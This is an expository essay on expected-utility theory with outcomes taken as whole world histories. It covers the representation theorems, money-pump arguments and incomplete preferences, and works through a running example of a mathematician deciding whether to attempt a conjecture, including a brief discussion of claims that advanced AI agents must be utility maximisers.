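# Expected-utility maximisation over world histories, and how far it fits human beings

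## What the model says about agents, outcomes and choice

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit its beliefs and wants. An agent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the term, is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Most choices have results that the agent cannot foresee, and the orthodox theory for such cases is expected-utility theory. In this theory, the agent gives every possible outcome a number, averages the numbers for each option, weighted by probability, and chooses the option with the highest average.

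In the most ambitious form of the theory, the outcomes are world histories, which are complete courses of events, including what the agent does and what happens outside its knowledge. The ideal agent scores every such history and follows the plan whose possible histories score best on average. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have worked with versions of this model, and they disagree about how far it applies to human beings.

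Expected-utility theory took its modern form between 1926 and 1954. In 1926 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, used expected utility to infer how strongly a person believes something from how she acts, and treated strength of belief as a matter of psychology. Three years later his *Probability and Partial Belief* replaced the psychological reading with a condition of consistency on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. Economists of the 1930s and 1940s were meanwhile rebuilding their subject on preferences and seemed to have eliminated utility. As Quiggin (2002) recounts in *Expected utility*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern brought it back almost at once because they needed it for their theory of games. They attached a number to each outcome and valued an uncertain prospect at the mean of those numbers, taking the probabilities as known. The statistician Leonard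 Savage did not assume known probabilities. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) derived a person's probabilities as well as her utilities from her preferences among acts.

### A mathematician's choice

A mathematician is deciding how to spend the next ten years. She can take a teaching post or try to prove a conjecture. If she sees the attempt through, it may end in a correct proof, a mistaken proof whose error she never discovers, or no proof. She might also give up after two years and teach. The table gives each history a letter, a utility, and a probability under two of her possible plans. The numbers are invented and stay the same whenever the example is used later.

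| History | What happens | Utility | Probability if she attempts to the end | Probability if she teaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | The attempt ends in a proof | 12 | 0.2 | 0 |
| T | She teaches from the start | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| S | She stops after two years and teaches | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| M | The attempt ends in a mistaken proof, and she never learns of the error | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| F | The attempt ends with no proof | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

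She chooses between strategies. A strategy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it might meet, given what it has observed so far. "Try to prove the conjecture" is not a strategy until it specifies what she will do if a promising lemma fails in the fourth year. Savage made the same point with the example of a cook making an omelette with an egg that might be rotten. One of the cook's options is "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", rather than just "break it into the bowl". The other options must be equally complete, so what looks like a chain of decisions becomes a single decision about a plan. History S has probability zero in both columns because neither plan includes a rule for stopping.

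Her preference ordering is her ranking of options by "at least as good as", from her own point of view. She ranks the five histories P, T, S, M, F, from best to worst. She cannot decide from that ranking alone, because the attempt might bring the history she likes best or either of the two she likes least, with teaching in between. She also needs to know how likely each history is, which the probabilities give, and how far apart the histories lie, which a utility function gives. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes in a way that represents the agent's preferences. F gets a zero only because the scale has to start somewhere, not because ten fruitless years are worth nothing.

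The expected utility of a strategy is the average of the utilities of its possible histories, with each history's probability as its weight. Writing s for a strategy and h for a history:

EU(s) = Σₕ P(h | s) · u(h)

P(h | s) is the probability of history h given that she follows strategy s, and u(h) is the utility of that history. The expected utility of the attempt is 0.2 × 12 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 2.5. Teaching brings T for certain, so its expected utility is 2. Under the model she should therefore attempt the proof, even though there is a 0.8 probability that she ends up with a history she ranks below teaching. A small change in the probabilities would reverse this result. If the chance of a proof were 0.15 and the chance of failure 0.75, the expected utility of the attempt would be 1.9 and she should teach.

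Textbooks usually write the formula with probabilities of states of the world, meaning conditions outside the agent's control, rather than probabilities of histories. An act together with a state yields an outcome. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, asks whether to spend a year living on a boat that has an even chance of being seaworthy. Living aboard has utility 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while staying at home has utility 100 either way, so living aboard has the higher expected utility, 110 to 100. The two versions of the formula agree as long as the choice of strategy does not alter the probabilities of the states. Together, a strategy and a fully described state determine the whole history, so P(h | s) is the total probability of the states in which s leads to h.

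As Thoma puts it, agents in the model must maximise expected utility or act as if they did, so they don't have to do this arithmetic.

### Why outcomes are whole histories

The model scores whole histories because people care about more than the final state or the state at each moment, though scoring only those would be simpler. People can care whether a promise was kept even if everyone has the same possessions ten years later either way. The mathematician may care a good deal whether her two years of research come before or after her eight years of teaching, though the activities are the same. She may also care whether somebody finds a hole in her proof fifty years after her death.

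Thoma reports a general rule from the philosopher James Joyce. If the agent would strictly prefer an outcome with some circumstance added to the same outcome without it, the outcome's description was incomplete. "Life on a boat, no storm damage" is incomplete by this rule, because Thoma would like it better with enough money for the year than without. An agent who may care about anything can keep applying the rule until the description covers the whole course of events. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an outcome as an object of non-instrumental preference, something the agent prefers for its own sake. This definition gives a related reason to treat complete histories as outcomes. Much of the value of a momentary state lies in what it leads to, but a complete history leads to nothing further, so the agent must value it for its own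 sake if at all.

The notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* contain a small case of the same kind. Emily cannot decide between a red mug and a blue one and more or less arbitrarily buys the red. Someone then offers her £1 to swap, and she refuses. If utility attaches only to which mug she ends up with, no assignment of numbers fits what she did. She would not have been undecided in the shop if she had valued the red mug more, and she would have taken the pound if she had valued them equally. Her choices can be fitted once the outcome includes giving up a mug she already owns, because she cares about changes as well as end results and a history includes both.

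Savage defined a consequence differently, as "anything that may happen to the person". He interpreted this broadly enough to include the well-being of others and even the will of God, but a flaw discovered after the mathematician's death happens to her only in a strained sense. Histories of the universe appear in his book as the largest of the things a person might be uncertain about. The model examined here also treats them as outcomes, which brings it closer to Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. As Thoma explains, Jeffrey defined outcomes so that each one entails both an act and a state.

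Savage doubted that anyone could make "the entire history of the universe" precise without losing the generality that made it attractive. He also thought it "utterly ridiculous" to expect a person to settle on one policy for the rest of her life in its smallest details, since no human being can plan even a picnic that way. He proposed working with small worlds, which are simplified problems that ignore most distinctions, but admitted that he could give no criteria for choosing them. In Thoma's account, Joyce holds that an agent may rely on a small problem to the extent that she is justified in believing the full one would have the same answer. This condition is sensible, but it requires her to make a judgement about a problem she cannot solve.

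The table above is one of these small worlds. P is an enormous class of histories. In some of them the proof makes her famous, and in others nobody reads it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out Jeffrey's rule for such classes, under which the utility of "A or B" is the average of the utilities of A and B, weighted by their probabilities given "A or B". If half the probability of P lay on histories worth 14 and half on histories worth 10, P would be worth 12. So the calculation with five letters can replace one over all the histories behind them, provided she has judged the averages correctly.

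### Why utility is not pleasure

Until the early twentieth century, most writers took utility to be a psychological quantity, often pleasure and the absence of pain. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the founders of modern utilitarianism, leaned towards the view that pleasure is both what matters morally and what motivates people. "Utility" could therefore refer to moral value or to motivation. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* keeps only the second sense, defining the utility of an outcome as how much the agent wants it. Bodily cravings, moral commitments, love, terror, and a picture of the sort of person one would like to be all count towards it, and the agent need not be conscious of all of them.

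A soldier might knowingly choose a painful death to save her comrades. Some hold that no one ever does this, and that anyone who seems to must be mistaken about where her own good lies. Perhaps they are right, but it would take evidence to show it, and defining utility as pleasure would settle the question without any. The definition would also misplace the fault that an egoist finds in the soldier when he calls her irrational. He objects to her goals, since she pursues them efficiently. If utility meant her own pleasure, he would have to say that she had failed to choose effective means to her ends.

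In M the mathematician wrongly believes until the end of her life that she has proved the conjecture, and her later years may feel just as they would have felt in P. If she scored histories only by how they feel, she might give both 12, which would raise the expected utility of the attempt from 2.5 to 3.6. She gives M a 1 because she wants the conjecture to actually be proved.

*Pinpointing Utility* quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition of utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". Under this definition, the numbers 12 and 2 mean, among other things, that she would be indifferent between teaching for certain and a one-in-six chance of P with F otherwise. They do not mean that a proof would please her six times as much as teaching.

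*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that one number should cover motives as different as duty and hunger because the agent has to make a single choice. She cannot take one course on moral grounds and another on emotional grounds, so her motives must somehow be weighed against each other. This is a fair argument for some overall verdict on her options, but a much weaker one for a verdict with the precision of a number. The notes concede that the precision is an idealisation.

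The model includes no test of whether an agent ought to have the goals she has. A manipulated person can maximise her expected utility by doing what her abuser wants, even if she ought to want something else. Thoma concludes that anyone who thinks some goals are irrational in themselves will find expected-utility theory incomplete at best.

### Standard, description and interpretation

Suppose the mathematician whose beliefs and wants are listed in the table takes the teaching post. Someone who uses the model as a standard of rationality will say that she made a mistake. Someone who uses it to describe behaviour will say that the theory is mistaken, because it predicted that she would attempt the proof. Someone who uses it to interpret her will suspect the table and conclude that she wants the proof less than the figure of 12 suggests, or thinks it less likely than 0.2.

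Savage wanted the first use. He meant his principles, he wrote, "to police my own decisions for consistency", much as one uses logic to catch contradictions among one's beliefs. He did not claim he could refute someone who understood the principles and still preferred her own taste. But he said that whenever he caught himself preferring one act to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, he felt the discomfort of a contradiction and found it easy to reverse one of the three preferences. This appeal to reflection will move only those who share the discomfort. Thoma also points out that the theory could be right about which actions are rational without being a good guide to choosing them. If most people are bad at working out expected utilities, they may do better with simple rules of thumb.

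Savage thought his theory was "crude and shallow" as a description of how people behave, though useful within limits. Logic has similar uses and limits as a description of how people think. People who believe the premises of an argument often believe its conclusion, so logic can predict their beliefs well enough in daily life. But people don't believe everything that follows from the axioms of mathematics; if they did, they would have no reason to study the subject. Economists have still learned a good deal by using Savage's theory to describe behaviour. Thoma mentions the demand for insurance, which is hard to understand without some theory of choice under uncertainty.

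An observer can run the calculation backwards, inferring an agent's probabilities and utilities from her choices. Ramsey used this approach in 1926 to measure how much a person wants things and how firmly she believes them. The philosopher Donald Davidson later extended it to what a person takes sentences to mean. He held that one can infer an agent's attitudes from her actions only by assuming that the attitudes are rationally coherent. Suppose an observer knows the mathematician's probabilities and all her utilities except the one for P, and sees her begin the attempt. If she is maximising, then 0.2 × u(P) + 0.1 must be at least 2, so u(P) is at least 9.5. Since the observer assumed that she maximises, he cannot cite this result as evidence that she does.

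How much the model explains depends on what a preference is. Many economists favour revealed preference, the view that a preference is inferred from, or consists in, what the agent chooses. Savage leaned the same way and wanted decisions, at least in principle, to settle what a person prefers, without appeal to introspection. But if preferring an option consists in choosing it, the preference cannot also be the reason for the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. The phrase "at least as good as, from the agent's point of view" fits the philosophers' view.

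On either reading, an observer can learn little from a single choice. If the observer doesn't know how much the mathematician wants the proof or how likely she thinks success is, her attempt could be explained by a strong desire with little confidence or a modest desire with more confidence. A utility of 100 for P with a probability of 0.05 would explain her behaviour as well as a utility of 12 with a probability of 0.2. To tell these apart, the observer has to see her make other choices, and choices between gambles whose odds she knows are the most informative.

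## From an ordering of histories to a utility function

The mathematician ranks her five histories P, T, S, M, F. It is easy to assign numbers that match this order, but the averages of those numbers may be meaningless. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences among gambles instead of a ranking of histories, which let them derive numbers that she can meaningfully average.

### Numbers that keep the order

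Suppose her ranking is complete, so that of any two histories she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose it is also transitive, so that if g is at least as good as h, and h is at least as good as k, then g is at least as good as k. Finally, suppose the histories are countable, meaning that they can be written in a list h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on that eventually reaches each of them. The list can be in any order.

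Give the first history on the list a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and keep halving. The utility of a history is the total weight of all the histories that it is at least as good as. With ≿ for "at least as good as":

u(h) = Σ 2⁻ⁿ, summed over every n for which h ≿ hₙ

If she prefers g to h, then by transitivity g's number includes every weight that h's number includes. It also includes g's own weight, which h's number does not, so g has the higher number. If she is indifferent between two histories, their numbers include the same weights and are equal. If the list follows the order of her table, the numbers for P, T, S, M and F are 31/32, 15/32, 7/32, 3/32 and 1/32.

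Some rankings of larger sets cannot be represented by such numbers. Let histories differ in two quantities that vary continuously, x for how long humanity survives and y for how much she earns. Suppose she puts any gain in x, however small, ahead of any gain in y. This ranking is called lexicographic because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. If a utility function represented it, then for each x the history with y = 1 would have a higher number than the history with y = 0, and some fraction would lie between the two numbers. The intervals between these pairs of numbers could not overlap for different values of x, because a longer survival with y = 0 still ranks above a shorter one with y = 1. Each value of x would therefore have its own fraction. But there are uncountably many values of x and only countably many fractions,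 so no such function exists.

The economist Gérard Debreu published this example in 1954. A utility function can still exist when there is a continuum of histories. For example, someone who cares only about earnings can use earnings as her utility function.

### What the order leaves out

If the utility of P is changed from 12 to 3, the ranking stays the same, but the expected utility of the attempt falls from 2.5 to 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7. Teaching still has an expected utility of 2, so she should now teach. A utility function is ordinal if only the order of its numbers matters. To take averages, she needs a cardinal one, in which the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter.

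This affects a claim by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a book about how to specify the goals of artificial agents. Hibbard treats outcomes as finite sequences of actions and observations, of which there are countably many. He observes that a utility function can represent any complete and transitive preferences over these outcomes. One can then score each lottery, meaning a set of outcomes with probabilities attached, by its average utility. The resulting preferences among lotteries satisfy the remaining axioms of expected-utility theory. He concludes that completeness and transitivity are sufficient if we are willing to derive preferences among lotteries from preferences among outcomes.

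Each step is correct, but the ordering does not determine which numbers to average. With the halving weights above, the attempt scores 0.225 and teaching about 0.469. If the weights are instead 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on, with the same list, P and T receive 0.11111 and 0.01111, the other three histories receive less, and the order is unchanged. But the attempt now scores about 0.022 and teaching about 0.011, so the advice reverses. What she should do therefore depends on the weights, and her ranking of the five histories gives no reason to prefer either set.

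Hibbard's conclusion is more reasonable for a designer, who is free to choose an agent's utilities, than for someone trying to represent a person's existing wants. Hibbard also argues that an agent can still make decisions if its preferences among lotteries violate the axioms of continuity and independence, described below. He is right, because a complete and transitive ranking of the available lotteries is enough to pick one. But such an agent does not maximise the average of any utility function, and he grants that its decisions may change in unintuitive ways as the probabilities change.

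In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran describes an orthodox view, held by Savage and Jeffrey, that takes preferences among uncertain prospects as basic and derives utilities from them.

### The four axioms

A lottery p assigns each history a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. The mixture αp + (1 − α)q gives lottery p with probability α and lottery q with probability 1 − α. If the mathematician tosses a fair coin to decide between attempting and teaching, she faces the mixture in which P has probability 0.1, T 0.5, M 0.05 and F 0.35. We write p ≻ q when she prefers p to q, and p ∼ q when she is indifferent between them.

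| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can compare any two lotteries | p ≿ q or q ≿ p |
| Transitivity | Her comparisons fit into one ranking | If p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r |
| Continuity | No lottery is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it always decides the matter | If p ≻ q ≻ r, there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 with αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r |
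| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change how she compares them | If p ≻ q and 0 < α ≤ 1, then αp + (1 − α)r ≻ αq + (1 − α)r; likewise with ∼ in place of ≻ |

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote these axioms in Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The table gives the standard continuity axiom, which applies only when the preferences between the lotteries are strict. Li's printed version also applies when q ties with p. In that case it requires some mixture of p with a worse lottery to be strictly better than p, which independence rules out. Only an agent indifferent between all lotteries could satisfy Li's version together with the other axioms.

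The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers p to q exactly when p has the higher expected value of u. That anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms can be proved with simple arithmetic. Proving the converse requires a way to construct u.

### Building the scale

With finitely many histories, completeness and transitivity guarantee a best and a worst, here P and F. Give P the number 1 and F the number 0. (If she were indifferent between P and F, she would be indifferent between all the histories, and they could share one number.)

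If a gamble brings P with some probability and F otherwise, independence implies that she prefers a higher probability of P. For example, lowering the chance of P from a half to a quarter is the same as giving her a half chance of the original gamble and a half chance of F. She prefers the original gamble to F, so by independence she also prefers it to this mixture.

The next step is to find, for each remaining history, a gamble between P and F that she ranks equal to it. For teaching (T), continuity implies that some of these gambles are better and some are worse. Since a higher chance of P is always better, a single probability v of P separates the better gambles from the worse, and at v she must be indifferent. If she preferred the gamble at v to teaching, then by continuity she would still prefer it with a slightly lower chance of P, so v would not be the dividing point. The same argument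 with a slightly higher chance of P shows that she cannot prefer teaching. The probability v is the history's utility, which on her figures is 1/6 for T, 1/8 for S and 1/12 for M.

Finally, independence lets her replace any history in a lottery with its matching gamble without making the lottery better or worse. The attempt gives P with probability 0.2, M with 0.1 and F with 0.7. Replacing M with a 1/12 chance of P gives a total chance of P of 0.2 + 0.1 × 1/12, or about 0.208. Teaching is as good as a 1/6 chance of P, or about 0.167. She prefers the higher chance, so she prefers attempting the proof. In general, the matching chance for a lottery is Σₕ p(h) · u(h), which is its expected utility.

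The replacement step treats a gamble whose prize is another gamble as equivalent to a single draw with the same final odds. If the agent enjoys the suspense of a second draw, the descriptions of the histories have to include that suspense. With infinitely many histories, there may be no best or worst one. In that case, we start with any two histories where the agent prefers one to the other, and extend the scale beyond them.

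A mathematician who gives P a utility of 3 would need a two-thirds chance of P to match teaching, whereas one who gives it 12 would need only a one-sixth chance. Both rank the five histories in the same order, so only asking them about gambles would reveal the difference.

The utility function is unique except for its scale and zero point. If u represents her preferences, so does a · u + b for any positive a and any b, and these are the only functions whose expected values do. This is because choosing numbers for P and F fixes the number for T, which must lie one-sixth of the way from F to P. Adding 10 to every utility in her table gives the attempt 12.5 and teaching 12, so she decides as before. But P is now worth 22 and T 12, so P no longer has six times the utility of T. As in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, ratios of differences stay the same, but ratios of the numbers themselves do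 not. We also can't tell from her preferences how one unit on her scale compares with one unit on somebody else's.

### Where the probabilities come from

The mathematician's 0.2 chance of a proof doesn't come from a device with known odds, such as a roulette wheel, so her case calls for Savage's theorem rather than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. As Gaifman and Liu (2018) summarise it in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, her preferences among acts determine both a probability distribution over the states of the world and a utility function if they satisfy Savage's postulates.

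Her bets can reveal these probabilities. Suppose that, for the same prize, she would rather bet on a certain lemma being true than on a die landing six, but would rather bet on a coin landing heads than on the lemma. Her probability for the lemma must then lie between 1/6 and 1/2, and bets at odds between these would narrow the range. Savage's method needs preferences over a very large collection of acts, including some that nobody could perform, such as one that yields a correct proof of the conjecture in states where it is false.

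In the theory that Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed, probability and utility both attach to propositions, or events. *Coherent care* explains that an available act in this theory is an event the agent can make true, whereas in Savage's theory it is a function from states to outcomes. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* favours the Jeffrey–Bolker theory partly because the agent need not consider things she takes to be impossible. A drawback is that her preferences no longer fix her probabilities completely unless her utilities are unbounded both above and below.

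In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski, a researcher on the foundations of rational agency, objects to a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, possible worlds are complete physical configurations of the universe, the utility function assigns each of them a number, and a computer could calculate that number as accurately as one likes. Demski gives the example of an agent who gains 10 for pushing a button on any day it likes and loses 10 if it never does. No program can calculate the utility of every complete history in this example. If the agent never pushes the button, a program that searches for the day of the push never finishes, because however many days it has checked, the push could still come later.

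In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the agent only needs a probability that it will ever push the button, and it can lower that probability as the days pass. It can evaluate events without first having a utility for every complete world. The axioms do not require complete worlds to exist, since it might always be possible to describe an event in more detail. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

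A reviewer of the post agreed that an agent should not have to define its preferences in terms of particles, but doubted that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory solves the problem. The theory does not specify which language the propositions are in or how their utilities change with evidence. The button example also depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. Suppose the agent picks a computer program at random and pushes the button when the program halts. The chance that it pushes the button on any given day is computable, but the chance that it ever does so is not. Demski has shown that the theory does not need complete histories, which helps if they seem too large to evaluate, but calculating expected utility may be just as intractable as before.

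### Why avoid cycles?

The representation theorems show what follows from the axioms but give no reason to obey them. The usual reason given is that an agent who breaks the axioms is open to a money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together leave it worse off by its own ranking.

Suppose the mathematician is choosing between three teaching contracts. Contract A pays £40,000 and leaves three days a week for research, B pays £43,000 and leaves two, and C pays £46,000 and leaves one. She chooses by research days when two salaries are within £5,000 of each other, and by salary otherwise. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She holds C, and the dean offers her B for £20. She accepts, then pays another £20 to move from B to A and another £20 to move from A to C. She now has the contract she started with and is £60 poorer. *Money-Pump Arguments*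 (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with a dean who plays a similar trick.

She can escape this version by looking ahead. If she accepts the first two trades, she will accept the third and end up with C, having lost £60. She would rather have B and lose £20, so she should refuse the second trade. The first trade is then a good one, because it gets her B, which she prefers to C even after the fee. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore treats the simple argument as seriously flawed, and *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that it describes someone who thinks every choice is her last.

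*A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* describes a better pump, which works on people who look ahead. At every stage, reasoning backwards from the last choice leads the agent to end the dealing. Unlike an earlier pump of this kind, it does not depend on the assumption that she would keep trusting her own rationality even after an irrational move. In a pump of this shape, the dean offers her A for a fee of £20. If she declines, he will offer her B free, and if she declines that too, he will let her choose between A and C free. She foresees that at the last stage she would choose C over A. At the second stage she would therefore take B, since she prefers it to C. She prefers A to B even with the fee, so she pays £20 for A now, although she could have had it free by declining twice and then choosing it.

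She might resolve at the start to hold out for the free A. Decision theorists call this resolute choice, and Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against it. To carry out the plan, she would have to choose A at the last stage even though she prefers C, so she would keep her money only by acting against her preference. I think this money pump gives a good reason to avoid cycles of strict preference, at least for someone who wants to follow her preferences at each step and cares about the money.

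Transitivity requires more than the absence of such cycles. In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) points out that the classic pump does not cover other violations of transitivity. For example, someone might be indifferent between each salary in a long series and the next, which is one pound lower, yet still prefer the first salary to the last. Mongin considers Gustafsson's (2010) the most interesting attempt to close this gap. It replaces the three options with three lotteries and applies a dominance principle to them.

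A money pump can also be built against someone who violates independence. Suppose she prefers p to q, but prefers an even chance of q or r to an even chance of p or r. She holds the even chance of p or r and pays to exchange it for the even chance of q or r. If the coin then gives her q, she pays again to exchange q for p. Whichever way the coin lands, she has less than if she had never traded. She could again protect herself by looking ahead, so a convincing version needs a more careful design. *Money-Pump Arguments* claims to give compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only an argument that is almost a money pump for continuity. A person who would not accept the slightest risk of F for any chance of P violates continuity, and it is hard to see what she is certain to lose by it.

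### Is completeness a requirement of reason?

Writers on AI safety have often argued that sufficiently advanced AI agents will maximise expected utility, on the grounds that theorems show any other agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that no such theorems exist. Dominated strategies do not appear in the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, or Jeffrey and Bolker. Dutch book arguments, which show that an agent with incoherent degrees of belief will accept bets that guarantee a loss, place conditions only on beliefs, not on preferences. The complete class theorem does connect undominated strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

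*Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) shows, in the tradition of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, that an agent with a price for every gamble avoids a sure loss exactly when an expectation represents its preferences. Such an agent can already compare any two gambles, so the theorem cannot be a reason to become one.

Completeness requires that an agent who has no preference between two options be indifferent between them. Thornley argues that there is another way to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once a dollar is added to it. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. If she were indifferent between the egg and the album,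 she would prefer the egg with the dollar. Completeness may seem trivial because she has to choose something, but she can choose without preferring either option or being indifferent between them.

van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact conditions under which tests of this kind reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the tests need not show any problem for rational choice, and arguably show one only if the preferences are complete. The example makes this plausible. If her preferences were complete, she would have to be indifferent between the album and the egg, and also between the album and the egg with a dollar, while preferring the egg with a dollar to the egg. That breaks transitivity, whereas a gap does not.

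The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money-pump argument for completeness in 1997. Suppose the woman starts with the egg and a dollar. She may exchange them for the album, since she does not prefer what she has. She may then exchange the album for the egg alone, since she does not prefer the album. She has lost a dollar, even though she knew both offers from the start. But her preferences did not require either trade. Thornley proposes that she avoid the loss by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She has given up the egg with the dollar, so she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album.

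Thornley also argues that the policy never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what choices are coming and reasons backwards from the last one. Suppose she turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y if she prefers X to Y, so it could conflict with her preferences only if she also preferred Y to Z. By transitivity, she would then prefer X to Z as well. She would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than X, and would have taken X. The policy therefore differs from the resolution to hold out for contract A, which required her to take A when she preferred C.

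Gustafsson defends completeness as a requirement of rationality, not as a prediction about artificial agents. He relies on a principle of precaution, roughly that an agent should avoid a situation in which she might make herself worse off and could not make herself better off. Critics reply that she can enter the situation and make the harmless choice. The dispute also depends on whether options she can no longer reach may affect what it is rational for her to choose now, as Thornley's policy requires. Someone who thinks rational choice depends only on what lies ahead will find it arbitrary to keep the album because of an egg she has already given up. But she has no preference against keeping it, and arbitrariness alone does not make her choice irrational. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, by an unconvinced reader of Gustafsson's book, adds that his money pumps for the other axioms presuppose completeness,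 so doubts about completeness extend to them.

Some of Thornley's critics think the dispute is largely verbal. They say that every theorem has conditions, that a summary in English need not list them all, and that the result follows from the complete class theorem if we assume completeness and transitivity. Thornley accepts the mathematics but regards completeness as the condition in doubt. Other critics object that an agent who follows the policy has in effect completed its preferences, since after giving up the egg with the dollar it behaves exactly as if it preferred the album to the egg. That is a fair description of its later behaviour, but it does not show that the agent had to have the preference beforehand, and the agent could equally well have kept the egg.

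*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) notes that the economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. The paper represents incomplete preferences by a family of utility functions, in a setting that draws on quantum theory. For example, suppose the mathematician cannot decide whether a proof is worth 12 or 3, and prefers one strategy to another only if it does better on both figures. The attempt has an expected utility of 2.5 if a proof is worth 12 and 0.7 if it is worth 3, while teaching has a utility of 2 in either case, so she has no preference between them. She would still have none if the utility of teaching rose to 2.1.

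In the model, she chooses a complete strategy at the start, when the gap does her no harm. She can discard any strategy that does worse on both figures and choose any of the rest. Either choice alone is consistent with maximising expected utility. Attempting the proof fits a utility function that values a proof at more than 9.5, and teaching fits one that values it at less. Over several separate decisions, she might act on a high figure in one and a low figure in another, in which case no single utility function would fit them all. That alone does not make her irrational by her own standards, as long as no other combination of choices would have done better on both figures.

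## How the ideal agent chooses a strategy

The ideal agent chooses a strategy using its utilities for histories and its probabilities for how events might go. It lists the strategies open to it, finds the probability distribution over histories that each one produces, averages the utilities under each distribution, and takes the strategy with the highest average. If several strategies tie for the highest average, it can take any of them.

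So far the mathematician has compared teaching with an attempt that never stops. In a real attempt, she would learn more along the way. Suppose that after two years her method may settle a simpler version of the conjecture, which would be a promising sign. This sign appears in every case that leads to a proof (P) or a mistaken proof (M). It also appears in some of the cases that lead to failure (F), and these make up 0.1 of F's 0.7 probability. The total probability of a sign is therefore 0.4.

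A strategy determines everything the agent does, and the world determines the rest. A history therefore has probability zero under a strategy if it contains an act the strategy would not produce. Otherwise, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its events, each given what came before. The sign appears with probability 0.4 and a proof follows half of the time, so P has probability 0.2.

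| Strategy | Probabilities of the histories | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Teach from the start | T 1 | 2 |
| Research to the end, sign or no sign | P 0.2, M 0.1, F 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Research, and stop after two years if there is no sign | P 0.2, M 0.1, F 0.1, S 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Research, and stop after two years if there is a sign | S 0.4, F 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Research, and stop after two years in any case | S 1 | 1.5 |

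She should start the research and give it up if no sign appears, because this strategy has the highest expected utility, 0.2 × 12 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 3.4. Being able to stop adds 0.9 to the expected utility of the attempt, and it can change which option is best. When the chance of a proof was 0.15 and the chance of failure 0.75, the attempt had an expected utility of 1.9, lower than that of teaching. If she can stop, and the sign still misleads her with probability 0.1, the attempt's expected utility is 0.15 × 12 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.65 × 1.5 = 2.875, higher than that of teaching.

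### Working backwards from the last choice

She can reach the same answer without listing whole strategies. She works out what she would do at her last choice, then takes that as given when she considers the choice before it. This is backward induction, the same reasoning used to avoid the simple money pump.

After a sign, the chance of a proof is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and M and F have a chance of 0.25 each. Continuing is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 6.25, against 1.5 for stopping, so she would continue. Without a sign, only failure is possible, so continuing is worth 0 and she would stop. At the start, research is worth 0.4 × 6.25 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 3.4, and teaching is worth 2. *Why MEU?*, a chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, calls this approach sophisticated, in contrast to a myopic approach that treats each choice as if it were the only one the agent will face.

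The two methods agree because the average splits into parts. Write o for what she observes after two years, either a sign or none. For any strategy that starts with research,

EU(s) = Σₒ P(o) · Σₕ P(h | o, s) · u(h)

Her response to a sign affects only one part of the sum, and her response to no sign affects only the other. She can therefore maximise each part separately, and the best plan combines the best responses. A best plan can include a foolish instruction only for situations to which the plan gives probability zero, where it does not lower the average. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, state a similar result for agents that may interact with the world forever: a strategy that is optimal at the start remains optimal later, except with probability zero.

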